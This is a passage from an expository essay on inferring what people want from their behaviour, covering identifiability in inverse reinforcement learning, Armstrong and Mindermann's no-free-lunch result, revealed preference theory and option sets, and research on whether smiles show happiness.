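Suppose she goes on to the second-last episode 73% of the time, and from there to the last episode 73% of the time too. The last episode must be worth 1, and having the choice of whether to read it is worth ln(e + 1), or 1.31. Reading the second-last episode gives her that choice plus the episode's own value. This total must also be 1, because she goes on equally often, so the episode's own value is −0.31. She treats both episodes the same way, even though she finds the second-last one dull and reads it to reach the ending.

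Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues used this anchor on real serial fiction and concluded that publishers do better to charge for the gripping episodes and leave the weak ones free. That conclusion depends partly on the assumption that stopping is worth 0. If the reader in the example needs sleep, and stopping is worth 0.5, then the last episode is worth 1.5. The model fits equally well with either anchor, so researchers can't detect a wrong one from the fit.

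The other remedy is to watch the same person in a different environment. Closing the park would work, because the two explanations predict different things about what she does next. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't matter because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice. The environments have to differ in where actions lead, so repainting the park gates would not help.

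Observing people with different discount factors can also distinguish between values. Rolland and colleagues consider two experts who act in the same environment with the same rewards but differ in how much they discount the future. A walker who halves the value of anything one step away would turn left on 73% of days if she loves the dog, but on 62% if she loves the park, because the park comes after the turn.

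An observer who can choose the environments may not need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm for which the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. Going from a thousand situations to a million would at most double the bound on the number of environments. But few observers can rearrange a person's world, and these results assume that her rewards stay the same when her surroundings change. That assumption may fail if, for example, she moves to a city without parks and comes to like markets.

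### When the person makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair made up of her reward function, R, and her planner, p, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if putting R into p gives her policy, π.

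The observer's task is easiest if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. More watching would then add nothing, and the only step left would be to split this policy into a planner and a reward function.

Their no-free-lunch theorem states that any reward function can be half of a compatible pair. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the walker's actual policy whatever reward function it is given. So she may love the park, or she may hate it and be very bad at avoiding it. Closing the park doesn't help this time, because a strange enough planner can also account for what she does after the closure. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider this problem worse than the ambiguity about good choosers, which observing them in enough environments can remove.

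They compare the result to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison is a little loose, since what a person wants is presumably a fact about them, even though the theorem shows that their behaviour doesn't determine it.

A machine that acts on the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. Regret measures how much reward is lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines whose reward signal may be corrupted. For any policy π that the machine follows,

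max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

where the left side takes the worst reward function for π, and the right side takes the worst combination of reward function and policy. Suppose a robot has to choose between two options for the walker, and each may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The most it can lose is 2, by picking an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1. Tossing a coin lowers the worst average loss to 1. No strategy does better than that, and knowing her behaviour doesn't help, because her behaviour hasn't ruled out any reward function. The bound is only about what the robot can't exclude. It gives no probability that the loss will happen.

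### Why simple explanations don't help

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out a seemingly contrived planner that outputs the right policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They show that three absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair compatible with the policy can be.

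| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs her actual policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

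Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces the walker's policy. Adding this short step to a program for the pair therefore gives a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of the policy and a few more lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length.

A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to specify where and how far her behaviour departs from what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to include the size of this effect for this person, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to include many other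 biases.

Even if the observer finds the realistic pair of planner and reward function, a second pair fits the behaviour equally well. It puts a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner, which reverses the reward before planning, so the two signs cancel. If the realistic pair describes a mother who loves her children and sometimes forgets to pack their lunch, the second describes a mother who wishes them harm and fails at it almost every day. The second description is only two minus signs longer, but a robot that believed it would try to help the mother by harming her children.

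### Does the argument hold?

The length of a program depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their claim is false in some languages. Someone could design a language that writes the realistic pair as "0" and uses a million characters for every other pair. They therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short to write.

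The result depends heavily on this definition, because once those operations count as short, it follows almost immediately that the absurd pairs are simple. But the definition seems fair, since each operation takes a line or two in any ordinary programming language. A critic who chose a language in which human psychology had a short description would be building in the kind of assumptions about people that simplicity was supposed to make unnecessary.

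Other measures of complexity don't solve the problem. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, absurd pairs still have close to the minimum complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but not the mother's twin, whose two parts are as complex as those of the original.

The claim that the realistic pair is long is a conjecture, and I think it is the weakest part of the argument.

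Its evidence is that judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people asked about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choice, disagreed about which answer was rational and sometimes changed their minds. This shows that people's standards differ, but not how long the best description of a mind would be. The conclusion can hold without the conjecture, though. If the realistic pair were as short as the absurd ones, simplicity would give no reason to prefer any of them, and the mother would still be tied with her twin.

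People work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance eliminates the twin and two of the pairs in the table. It doesn't eliminate the walker who wants to do exactly what she does, and excluding her requires some view of which acts are mistakes. A shared view can also be wrong, as when a whole town misreads a foreigner in the same way.

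Looking inside the person might also help. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the matter, provided that a variable named "cards" really referred to cards, but brains don't have labelled variables.

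### Choices depend on beliefs

Alice's call is hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what she believes about Bob's hand. The same difficulty arises even when people plan well. A museum visitor who heads for the east wing may love the pottery there, or she may want to see the seascapes and not know that the museum moved them last month.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. If the reward is known, an observer can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that does this for professional tennis players, who presumably serve to win. If the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and the form of the beliefs is restricted in some ways, the directions of the players' serves reveal how they think each direction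 affects their chances. An observer needs to know something about either beliefs or rewards to infer the other.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a person's false belief can lead a machine to infer the wrong goal. A person watches two short clips of a robot on a grid and says which she prefers. She wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly. In one clip it moves left, away from the treasure, and she prefers that clip because she wrongly thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. A machine that knows the grid doesn't wrap round, and assumes that she knows it too, will infer that she sees a large reward on the left.

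Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to score each clip by the rewards in it plus V, the person's own, possibly mistaken, estimate of what will follow. The machine learns both parts from her choices. It can separate them because V is the same for two clips that end on the same square, so her choice between them depends only on the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the recovered rewards match her preferences if some reward function expresses those preferences and she judges every clip by one consistent picture of the future. The method suits people who compare clips for a machine. It is harder to apply to someone walking round a museum, who never gets to compare two visits that end in the same place.

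### Modelling the mistakes

If inference needs assumptions about error, one approach is to list the likely errors and estimate them along with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about the immediate future.

An invented example shows how behaviour can reveal such a bias. A pastry gives the walker 10 units of pleasure when she eats it and takes away 16 an hour later, when she is sluggish in a meeting. She divides anything one hour away by 2 and anything two hours away by 3. At the bakery counter the pastry is worth 10 − 8, or 2, so she buys it. At home an hour earlier it is worth 5 − 5.33, or −0.33, so she would rather not buy it. If she foresees this change, she will take a longer route to avoid the bakery, and buy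 a pastry whenever roadworks force her past it.

Someone with an ordinary discount factor would never both take the detours and buy the pastries. An extra hour's delay would shrink the pleasure and the downside in the same proportion, so a pastry that seemed worth buying at the counter would also have seemed worth buying when they thought about it at breakfast. The detours and the purchases together are therefore evidence of the bias. A softmax model can't represent this bias and will tend to attribute the purchases to a love of pastries.

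A list covers only the biases somebody thought to include. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead tried to learn the planner itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of this work, which they call a promising first try. The program starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise, then adapts it to fit someone who errs systematically. Starting near rationality is itself a normative assumption, but a sensible one, because it keeps the program well away from the mother's evil twin.

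*Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) tested how much it matters to get the bias right, using randomly generated decision problems and a simulated car. Wrongly assuming softmax choice harmed the inferred rewards far more than any difference between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because the reward at the top is too far away for her to consider. An observer who assumes softmax choice concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, even though her behaviour is no evidence about the top one.

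They also found that irrationality sometimes helps an observer who models it correctly. For example, the observer can infer how much the walker prefers the park from how often she ends up in the market. If she chose perfectly, she would go left every day, and the observer would learn only that she prefers the park.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Most of this work treats a person's policy as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning, such as someone trying out film genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

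They first assume only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average shortfall from the best choice goes to zero over time. The observer can then easily work out her favourite by predicting that she will repeat her last choice, but is not guaranteed to learn anything more. If she watches thrillers every night, she may love them and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. Both explanations fit, so the total error of any method can grow in proportion to the number of nights.

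The observer has a better chance of inferring her values if her choices follow the softmax formula and her estimates of her own enjoyment converge on the truth. The observer then only has to count how often she picks each genre and take logarithms. Her early experiments distort the counts, but the distortion shrinks as she makes more choices. Suppose she splits her first 30 nights equally between thrillers and musicals, then watches thrillers 90% of the time. The correct difference in worth is ln 9, or 2.20. The estimate from the counts is 0.85 after 60 nights, 1.99 after 600 and 2.15 after 3,000.

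Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on this error for one-off choices and for sequences of choices. These results are theoretical, and the researchers acknowledge that softmax choice is a poor account of people's limited abilities. Waiting through eight years of nightly films for a recommendation would also be impractical.

### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how far a small error in the model can throw off the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that it is possible to construct small biases in behaviour that make the inferred reward wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. It also proves that, under assumptions it describes as reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and it supports this with experiments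 on simulated and human data.

Suppose falling into the park fountain is worth 30 less to the walker than passing it. The softmax formula predicts that she will choose to fall in about once in ten trillion days, but she trips and falls in on one day in a thousand. An observer who mistakes these falls for choices infers a difference of ln 999, or about 6.9, and would infer the same if the true difference were 300. An error of only a thousandth in the model's probabilities can therefore produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

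This happens because logarithms are very steep near zero. If she took each of two streets at least a tenth of the time, an error of a thousandth in the probabilities would change the inferred difference by only about 0.01. Inferences are therefore most sensitive to small errors for things people almost never do, which include most of the things they would least want a machine to do for them.

More data doesn't fix a wrong model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a machine with an imperfect model of a world it can only partly see. One part of the paper's bound on the error in the reward shrinks as people supply more comparisons. Another part depends on how accurate the model is, and more comparisons don't reduce it.

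### A test with known priorities

Researchers can't check inferences about a person's reward function against the true one, because nobody can look it up. With language models, they can at least specify the priorities in advance. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models written instructions about how much to care about their own earnings, a partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. They used 23 such profiles with definite targets. The models then played three games in which these aims could conflict, and the researchers used a program to infer the priorities from the models' moves.

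The program also estimated the planner, allowing for discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous move, noisy choice and occasional random lapses. Its starting assumptions favoured good planning unless the moves suggested otherwise, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

The estimates followed the instructions quite well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. Extreme priorities were the easiest to identify, and smaller differences were harder to detect. For example, the average estimated weight on material payoffs was 0.471 for models told to use one third and 0.484 for models told to use one half. A program like this could distinguish someone who cares mainly about money from someone who cares mainly about the environment, but it might miss a moderate change in a person's values.

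The largest discrepancy was in a game about sharing a resource that can run out. Models told to care only about the environment received an average environmental weight of 0.423 there, compared with 0.985 under the same instruction in a game about preventing a shared loss, possibly because restraint in the resource game can protect both the environment and the player's own earnings. When two aims favour the same move, an observer can't tell from the move which aim was behind it.

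Another possibility is that the inference was right and the models didn't follow their instructions. Abels and colleagues found some support for this. They fixed the priorities at the instructed values, refitted only the planner, and predicted moves the program hadn't seen. The predictions were worse than when the program could also estimate the priorities, so the instructions alone don't seem to explain how the models played. But a utility function that left out one of the models' motives could produce the same result, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't establish a unique split between preferences and decision-making.

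## Purchases and the options a person had

Abels and colleagues knew every move their models could have made, because the rules of the games fixed the options. A shopper's options are almost as clear to anyone who knows what she spent and what everything cost, because they can work out what else she could have bought with the money. Paul Samuelson built a theory of choice on this idea in 1938. According to *GARP for Kids*, an experimental study of children's choices, he showed that economists could reason about rational choice from observable data alone, without assuming a hidden quantity such as utility.

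### What a purchase shows

Suppose coffee costs $1 a packet and tea costs $2. A woman buys 2 packets of coffee and 4 of tea, for $10. She could have bought 4 of coffee and 2 of tea for $8 instead, so she has revealed a preference for the combination she chose.

The preference is strict because the cheaper basket would have left her with $2, enough for two more packets of coffee. Anyone who likes having more would prefer 6 packets of coffee and 2 of tea to 4 of coffee and 2 of tea. She could have afforded the larger basket, so what she bought must be at least as good to her as that one, and therefore better than the cheaper one.

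The theory needs the assumption that people like having more. Without it, a shopper could be indifferent between all baskets and buy anything, so no record of purchases could count against the theory (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, because a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

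### The consistency test

The next week, coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1. The same woman buys 4 packets of coffee and 2 of tea, again for $10. Last week's basket would now cost $8, so she reveals a strict preference for the new basket over the old one. The week before, she revealed the opposite preference, so no single ranking of baskets can explain both purchases. Each week she bought more of the more expensive drink. If she had bought each basket in the other week, she would have had the same drinks for a total of $16 instead of $20.

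The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out loops of any length, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, if at least one of the preferences is strict. Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity satisfies it. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the more surprising converse, that if a record of purchases contains no such loop, some well-behaved utility function explains every purchase in it.

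Afriat's theorem also gives a way to find the function. It exists if there is a number u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

The basket she bought at time t is xₜ, and pₜ is the list of prices. The product pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more basket xₛ would have cost at time t. Each u is the utility of a basket, and each λ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to her at the time. For the coffee and tea, both cost differences are −2, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λ's are positive.

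Purchases that pass the test may still reveal very little about a person's preferences. Suppose she had bought 6 packets of coffee and 2 of tea in the first week, then 2 and 6 in the second. Each week, the basket she bought cost $10 and the other would have cost $14. The conditions hold whether u₁ is a little above u₂, a little below it or equal to it. She may prefer either basket, because she couldn't afford the other one in either week. Even when purchases rank two baskets, they don't show how strongly she prefers one. Krishnamurthy notes that any change to the utilities that keeps their order fits equally well.

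Failing the test is also hard to interpret. The woman may have been careless, she may take a high price as a sign of quality, or her sister, who drinks only coffee, may have come to stay in the second week. Afriat later proposed measuring how serious a failure is by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink to 80% of their original size, so she behaves like someone willing to waste up to a fifth of her money.

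### Acts without prices

Most acts don't come with a list of prices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the reasoning to them by treating any act as a choice from an option set, C, which may exist only implicitly. A grounding function, ψ, links each option to the course of events that it leads to. The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is then

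P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β r(ψ(b)))

where the sum runs over every option b in C. This is the softmax formula again, with β in place of 1/σ. If an option could lead to several outcomes, the formula uses their average reward.

The fraction's denominator includes every option the person had but didn't take. If she had only one option, the fraction is 1 whatever she wants, so her act gives no evidence about her preferences.

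Suppose a robot is carrying coffee to a sofa, and the direct route crosses a rug. Its owner sees two routes on a screen and picks the one that goes round the rug. In this comparison, the option set is the two routes, and each option leads to the route itself. If going round is worth 1 more to her and β is 1, she will pick it 73% of the time. Her choice is evidence about whether she wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not about whether she wants coffee, because both routes end at the sofa.

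Instead of comparing routes, she might push the robot's arm away from the rug while it moves. Her options are all the pushes she could have given it, in any direction and of any strength. A push changes the arm's position for a moment, but Jeon and colleagues interpret it as a whole new path, which starts and ends where the old one did but bends smoothly through the point she pushed the arm to. The robot can then compare this path with those that other pushes would have produced. It can learn from the fact that she didn't push harder, as well as from the direction of her push.

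If she switches the robot off, the option set is switching it off, which leaves it standing still, or doing nothing, which lets it finish the planned route. If standing still is worth 0 to her, the probability that she switches the robot off is 0.95 when the rest of the route is worth −3 and 0.27 when it is worth 1. Her act is therefore about 3.5 times as likely if the rest of the route was worth −3. It doesn't reveal what she would have liked the robot to do instead. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot could also learn from her decision to switch it off rather than correct it, since a push would probably have been enough if she only disliked the route.

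A robot can also learn what people value from the state of a room after they have left. In another of their examples, the robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a spotless carpet. The options are the states the room could be in by now, and each state is grounded in the histories that would have led to it. If people have lived there for a year, the spotless carpet suggests that they avoided walking on it. But if somebody laid the carpet this morning, spotless was almost the only option, so the robot should learn very little from it.

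The same reasoning applies to words. A robot told to keep out of the water could obey by not moving at all, but an owner who wanted that could have told it to stay where it was.

### Options that weren't there

Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer can easily be wrong about which options a person was implicitly choosing from. Edelman (2021), in an essay for designers and policymakers, gives several examples of how this mistake distorts our view of what people want. In one, Carla buys a car because there is no public transport where she lives. Her purchase shows only that she prefers owning a car to being unable to get around, but it is counted as a preference for cars. She may love driving, or she may have wanted a bus. A planner who takes rising car sales as evidence that nobody wants buses may cut the remaining routes, which will lead even more people to buy cars.

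Alex wants to move to a different city, but only if his friends move too. Suppose he and his three friends each get 3 from living in the new city together, 2 from staying where they are together, and 0 from moving alone. Each can decide only for himself, so he chooses between staying for 2 and moving alone for 0, and they all stay. An observer who thinks each of them was comparing cities will conclude that they prefer the old one. Watching them for longer won't correct the mistake, because none of them can choose on his own for the group to move. An offer that takes effect only if all four accept it would let them show that they prefer the new city.

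### Options that nobody noticed

An option can also be available without the person knowing about it. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheap, dull packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

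Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, show that choices sometimes reveal what a person noticed. They assume that if she hasn't noticed an option, removing it doesn't change which others she notices. Suppose a cyclist always goes to whichever of two shops has the larger range, or to the nearer one if the ranges are the same size. The far shop sells bikes A, B and D, the near one sells C and E, and she buys A. When B is discontinued, the ranges are the same size, so she goes to the near shop and buys C. Under ordinary revealed preference theory, these choices are contradictory, since A and C were on sale both times. Masatlioglu and colleagues infer that she must have noticed B, because its removal changed her choice, and that she prefers A to B. They rightly draw no conclusion about A and C, since she never compared them.

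They point out that, without some assumption about attention, one could always say a person noticed only what she chose. Any choices would then fit any preferences, as they do with an unrestricted planner.

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, calculate how much money would compensate people for a change in prices without needing to know whether they dislike an option or have overlooked it. Suppose a tax adds $1,000 to the fees of one private school. A family that would keep its children there regardless needs $1,000, while one that would switch schools if the fees rose by more than $400 needs only $400. An economist can find the share of families that need $400 or less by estimating what share would choose other schools if this one cost $400 more and every family had $400 more to spend. This estimate requires only data on demand. A school that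 a family has never heard of affects the calculation in the same way as one it detests, because the family won't choose either.

This works only if the tax doesn't change which schools families consider. If some parents rule out every school above a certain price, Bhattacharya and Martin can give only upper and lower bounds. The calculation also leaves out what a family would gain from hearing about a better school.

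Online shops often choose which options to show a customer by guessing what she likes. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) shows that ignoring this biases estimates of preferences. In an invented example, half of a bookshop's customers love crime novels and half don't. The shop offers a new crime novel and a biography to the crime lovers only, and 80% of them buy the novel while the rest buy the biography. Only 10% of the other customers would have chosen the novel. From its sales, the shop would conclude that its customers prefer the novel by four to one, although 55% of them would choose the biography. The paper adapts methods from causal inference to correct for this bias, using information about the people choosing.

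### The last apple

An observer can know what the options are and still misread the choice. The economist Amartya Sen imagines a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She takes nothing, because she doesn't want to be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. So adding a second apple, which she doesn't take, reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing. This violates the usual consistency conditions, yet her behaviour makes sense. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

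In his other example, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If the acquaintance had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. Adding an option that she was never going to take changes her choice, because it changes what she believes about her host.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, repair the theory by adding a list of what the norms forbid. Taking an apple is forbidden when it is the last one and allowed when there are two. They then require only that a person's choice be at least as good as the other permitted options. The guest passes this test, and her choice with two apples shows that she prefers an apple to nothing. But the list has to be based on something other than the person's choices. If an economist could write it after seeing them, it could forbid everything the person didn't choose,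 and then anybody would pass. The repair therefore supports Sen's point that an observer needs to know something besides the choices.

In the tea example, Bossert and Suzumura distinguish the items on the menu from their consequences. "Tea" might mean tea in an ordinary house, which the guest prefers to staying at home, or tea in a house where people take cocaine, which the guest likes less than staying at home. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, adding an option to the menu changes the grounding of one already on it.

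### Which mistakes do most harm

Freedman and colleagues used simulations to test different mistakes about the options a person had. A simulated person showed a robot the best route she had across a grid that contained lava. The robot inferred her rewards from this route, but was wrong about which routes she could have shown it. Freedman and colleagues then measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew her real options, on a scale where reaching the goal was worth 2.

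The median loss was zero in every class of mistake. Mistakes were also harmless on average when the best route was both open to the person and on the robot's list of her options. Average losses were larger when the best route was on the list but not open to her. In those cases, the average loss was 0.23 if the list included all her real options. If it left some of them out, the average was 2.06 and the worst loss was 24.7. There were only 24 trials of each kind, and a few very large losses account for most of the 2.06 average.

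Those disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list, so she seems to want the opposite of what she wants. The same can happen to people with little money. Suppose a tenant can afford only two flats, one with three damp rooms and one with two, and takes the one with two. A dry flat nearby is too expensive for her. An observer wonders whether each damp room adds 1 to a flat's value for her or subtracts 1, and assumes softmax choice with β = 1.

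| Flats the observer thinks she could afford | Chance of her choice if she likes damp | Chance if she dislikes damp | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three damp rooms, two damp rooms | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes damp |
| Three damp rooms, two damp rooms, none | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.3 to 1 that she likes it |
| Two damp rooms, none | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 to 1 that she likes it |

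The observer does worst in the last row, after leaving out the one flat that was worse than hers.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large option set, because it is then less likely to leave out bad options the person rejected. *I Know What You Meant* recommends the opposite. It criticises robots that assume people can demonstrate anything, and proves that underestimating a person's options has a better worst case than overestimating them. In the tenant's case, adding the dampest flat to the last row reduces the error, but only removing the dry flat gets the answer right. If the observer assumed she had no choice at all, the worst result would be learning nothing. This seems a good reason to err towards assuming fewer options when people are poor or have few abilities. Freedman and colleagues also mention a simpler remedy, which is for the robot to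 check the option set with the person.

### How far to trust a purchase

Edelman gives a fair account of why designers and policymakers rely on choices like purchases. Choices leave a record that others can check, reflect people's knowledge of their own circumstances, and force people to work out their real priorities. A man may tell his friends, without spending anything, that he would happily pay more for free-range eggs, then buy the cheapest box every week when he has to spend his own money.

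A man may buy cheap eggs because he has only $10 left until Friday. Revealed preference theory allows for this as long as the observer knows his budget, but it gives no way to compare how much he wants something with how much other people do. A banker who spends $200 on wine doesn't necessarily want it more than a cleaner wants the bus ride she pays $3 for. Adding up what people spend gives the banker's wishes more weight because he has more money.

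When someone buys a gift, an observer may know what options the buyer had but misunderstand what he was choosing. A man who buys his niece a heavy metal album chooses it because he thinks it will please her. A shop that assumes he will listen to it himself will keep recommending heavy metal to him.

Social pressure changes what happens if a person refuses. In Edelman's example, social pressure or a manipulative advertisement leads Dan to do something he later regrets, and his action still counts as a revealed preference. If Dan's colleagues are all buying $5 raffle tickets, his buying one may show only that he would rather lose $5 than look stingy. Edelman sees an advantage of revealed preferences in the fact that people often act in private, where they are not tempted to signal allegiances. This is a good reason to give more weight to private purchases.

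Habit mainly affects how much evidence repeated purchases provide. Suppose a woman signs up for a magazine, and signing up is twice as likely if she values it as if she doesn't. She then pays automatically every month for a year. An observer who treats the 12 payments as separate choices would calculate the evidence that she values the magazine as 4,096 to 1 (2¹²). But if she decided once and never thought about it again, the evidence is still only 2 to 1.

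### The reply that the theory isn't about minds

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that most of these objections don't apply to their view. When they say that Carla prefers the car, they mean only that she chose it from the options she had. The theory summarises choices and helps to predict new ones, and it doesn't matter what went on in her head. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a position like this. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* quotes their example of drug addicts whose purchases are found to be consistent. They say it would be absurd to conclude from this that addicts have no separate brain systems, and equally absurd to use brain science to refute an economic theory.

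The case for leaving minds out of economics has some merit. Krishnamurthy uses Afriat's test to find out whether an enemy radar is maximising anything, treating a drone's manoeuvres as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. The test doesn't require assuming that the radar has tastes. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* accepts that economics can ignore brains but not that it can ignore psychology, because economists also discuss mental states, such as how likely people think something is.

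The reply is weaker where the summary depends on what the person noticed. Whether the shopper chose one packet of peanuts over another or took the only one she saw is partly a fact about her mind. Similarly, the guest's two choices look inconsistent unless we take manners into account. A defender could count every packet on the shelf as an option, whether or not the shopper noticed it, but would then have to accept that "she prefers the flashy packet" might stop being true as soon as someone points out the other one.

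The reply also limits what anyone can do with the theory. A car dealer can treat Carla's purchase as a summary of what people like her do, and use it to estimate how many cars he will sell at a lower price, as long as the town stays the same. But a council deciding whether to start a bus service needs to know what she wanted when she bought the car, and the defenders themselves say her purchase was never meant to show that.

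## Smiles and other facial expressions

The man who bought his niece a heavy metal album watches her unwrap it, and she smiles. Her face seems to show him how she feels about the present, which the shop's records could not. He concludes that she likes heavy metal.

The uncle's conclusion assumes that his niece's values affect how she feels, that her feelings show on her face, and that he reads her face correctly. Her feelings may not match her values, since she may care a great deal about playing the guitar well but get no pleasure from an hour of scales. Her face may not match her feelings either. She may smile politely when she is disappointed, or be so delighted that she is absorbed in the track list and doesn't smile. Her uncle may also mistake a wince for a smile. Even if he is right that she is pleased, she may be pleased that he remembered her birthday, and never play the album.

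### Smiling at friends and smiling at pins

Most of the research is about whether people's faces show what they feel. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, watched bowlers over 1,793 balls. The bowlers often smiled when looking at and talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study, of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled when facing their friends. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, give the smiling rates as 4% for bowlers who weren't interacting with anyone and 42% for those who were. The corresponding rates were 12% and 27% for fans at a hockey game, and 12% and 62% for pedestrians.

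The hockey fans also smiled when things went well for their team, but pedestrians smiled only slightly more in good weather than in bad. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut compares the human smile to the bared teeth that other primates use to signal appeasement and friendliness.

A bowler who has just seen the pins fall may not have had time to smile before he turns round. In 1995 Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda avoided this problem by studying Olympic gold medallists at their award ceremonies. According to Crivelli and colleagues, the medallists smiled up to 76% of the time while receiving their medals or greeting the crowd, 10% of the time while waiting behind the podium, and 3% of the time during the national anthem. The waiting and the anthem each lasted about 20 seconds on average, which is long enough to smile, and some of the medallists later reported being about equally happy throughout.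 They may have smiled so little during the anthem out of good manners, but an observer who concluded that they weren't happy would still be wrong.

The psychologist David Matsumoto defends the older view that certain faces express certain emotions. He and Willingham looked for such faces at the 2004 Olympics. In photographs, 29 of 40 judo fighters who had just won a medal match showed a Duchenne smile, which lifts the mouth, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Many psychologists have regarded this smile as a sign of real happiness. Crivelli and colleagues object that a sports photographer's pictures are not a systematic sample. They filmed 55 winners at a Spanish under-23 championship for seven seconds after each match. Only 8 showed a Duchenne smile, all while gesturing to the audience. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners showed one after instant wins at international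 competitions.

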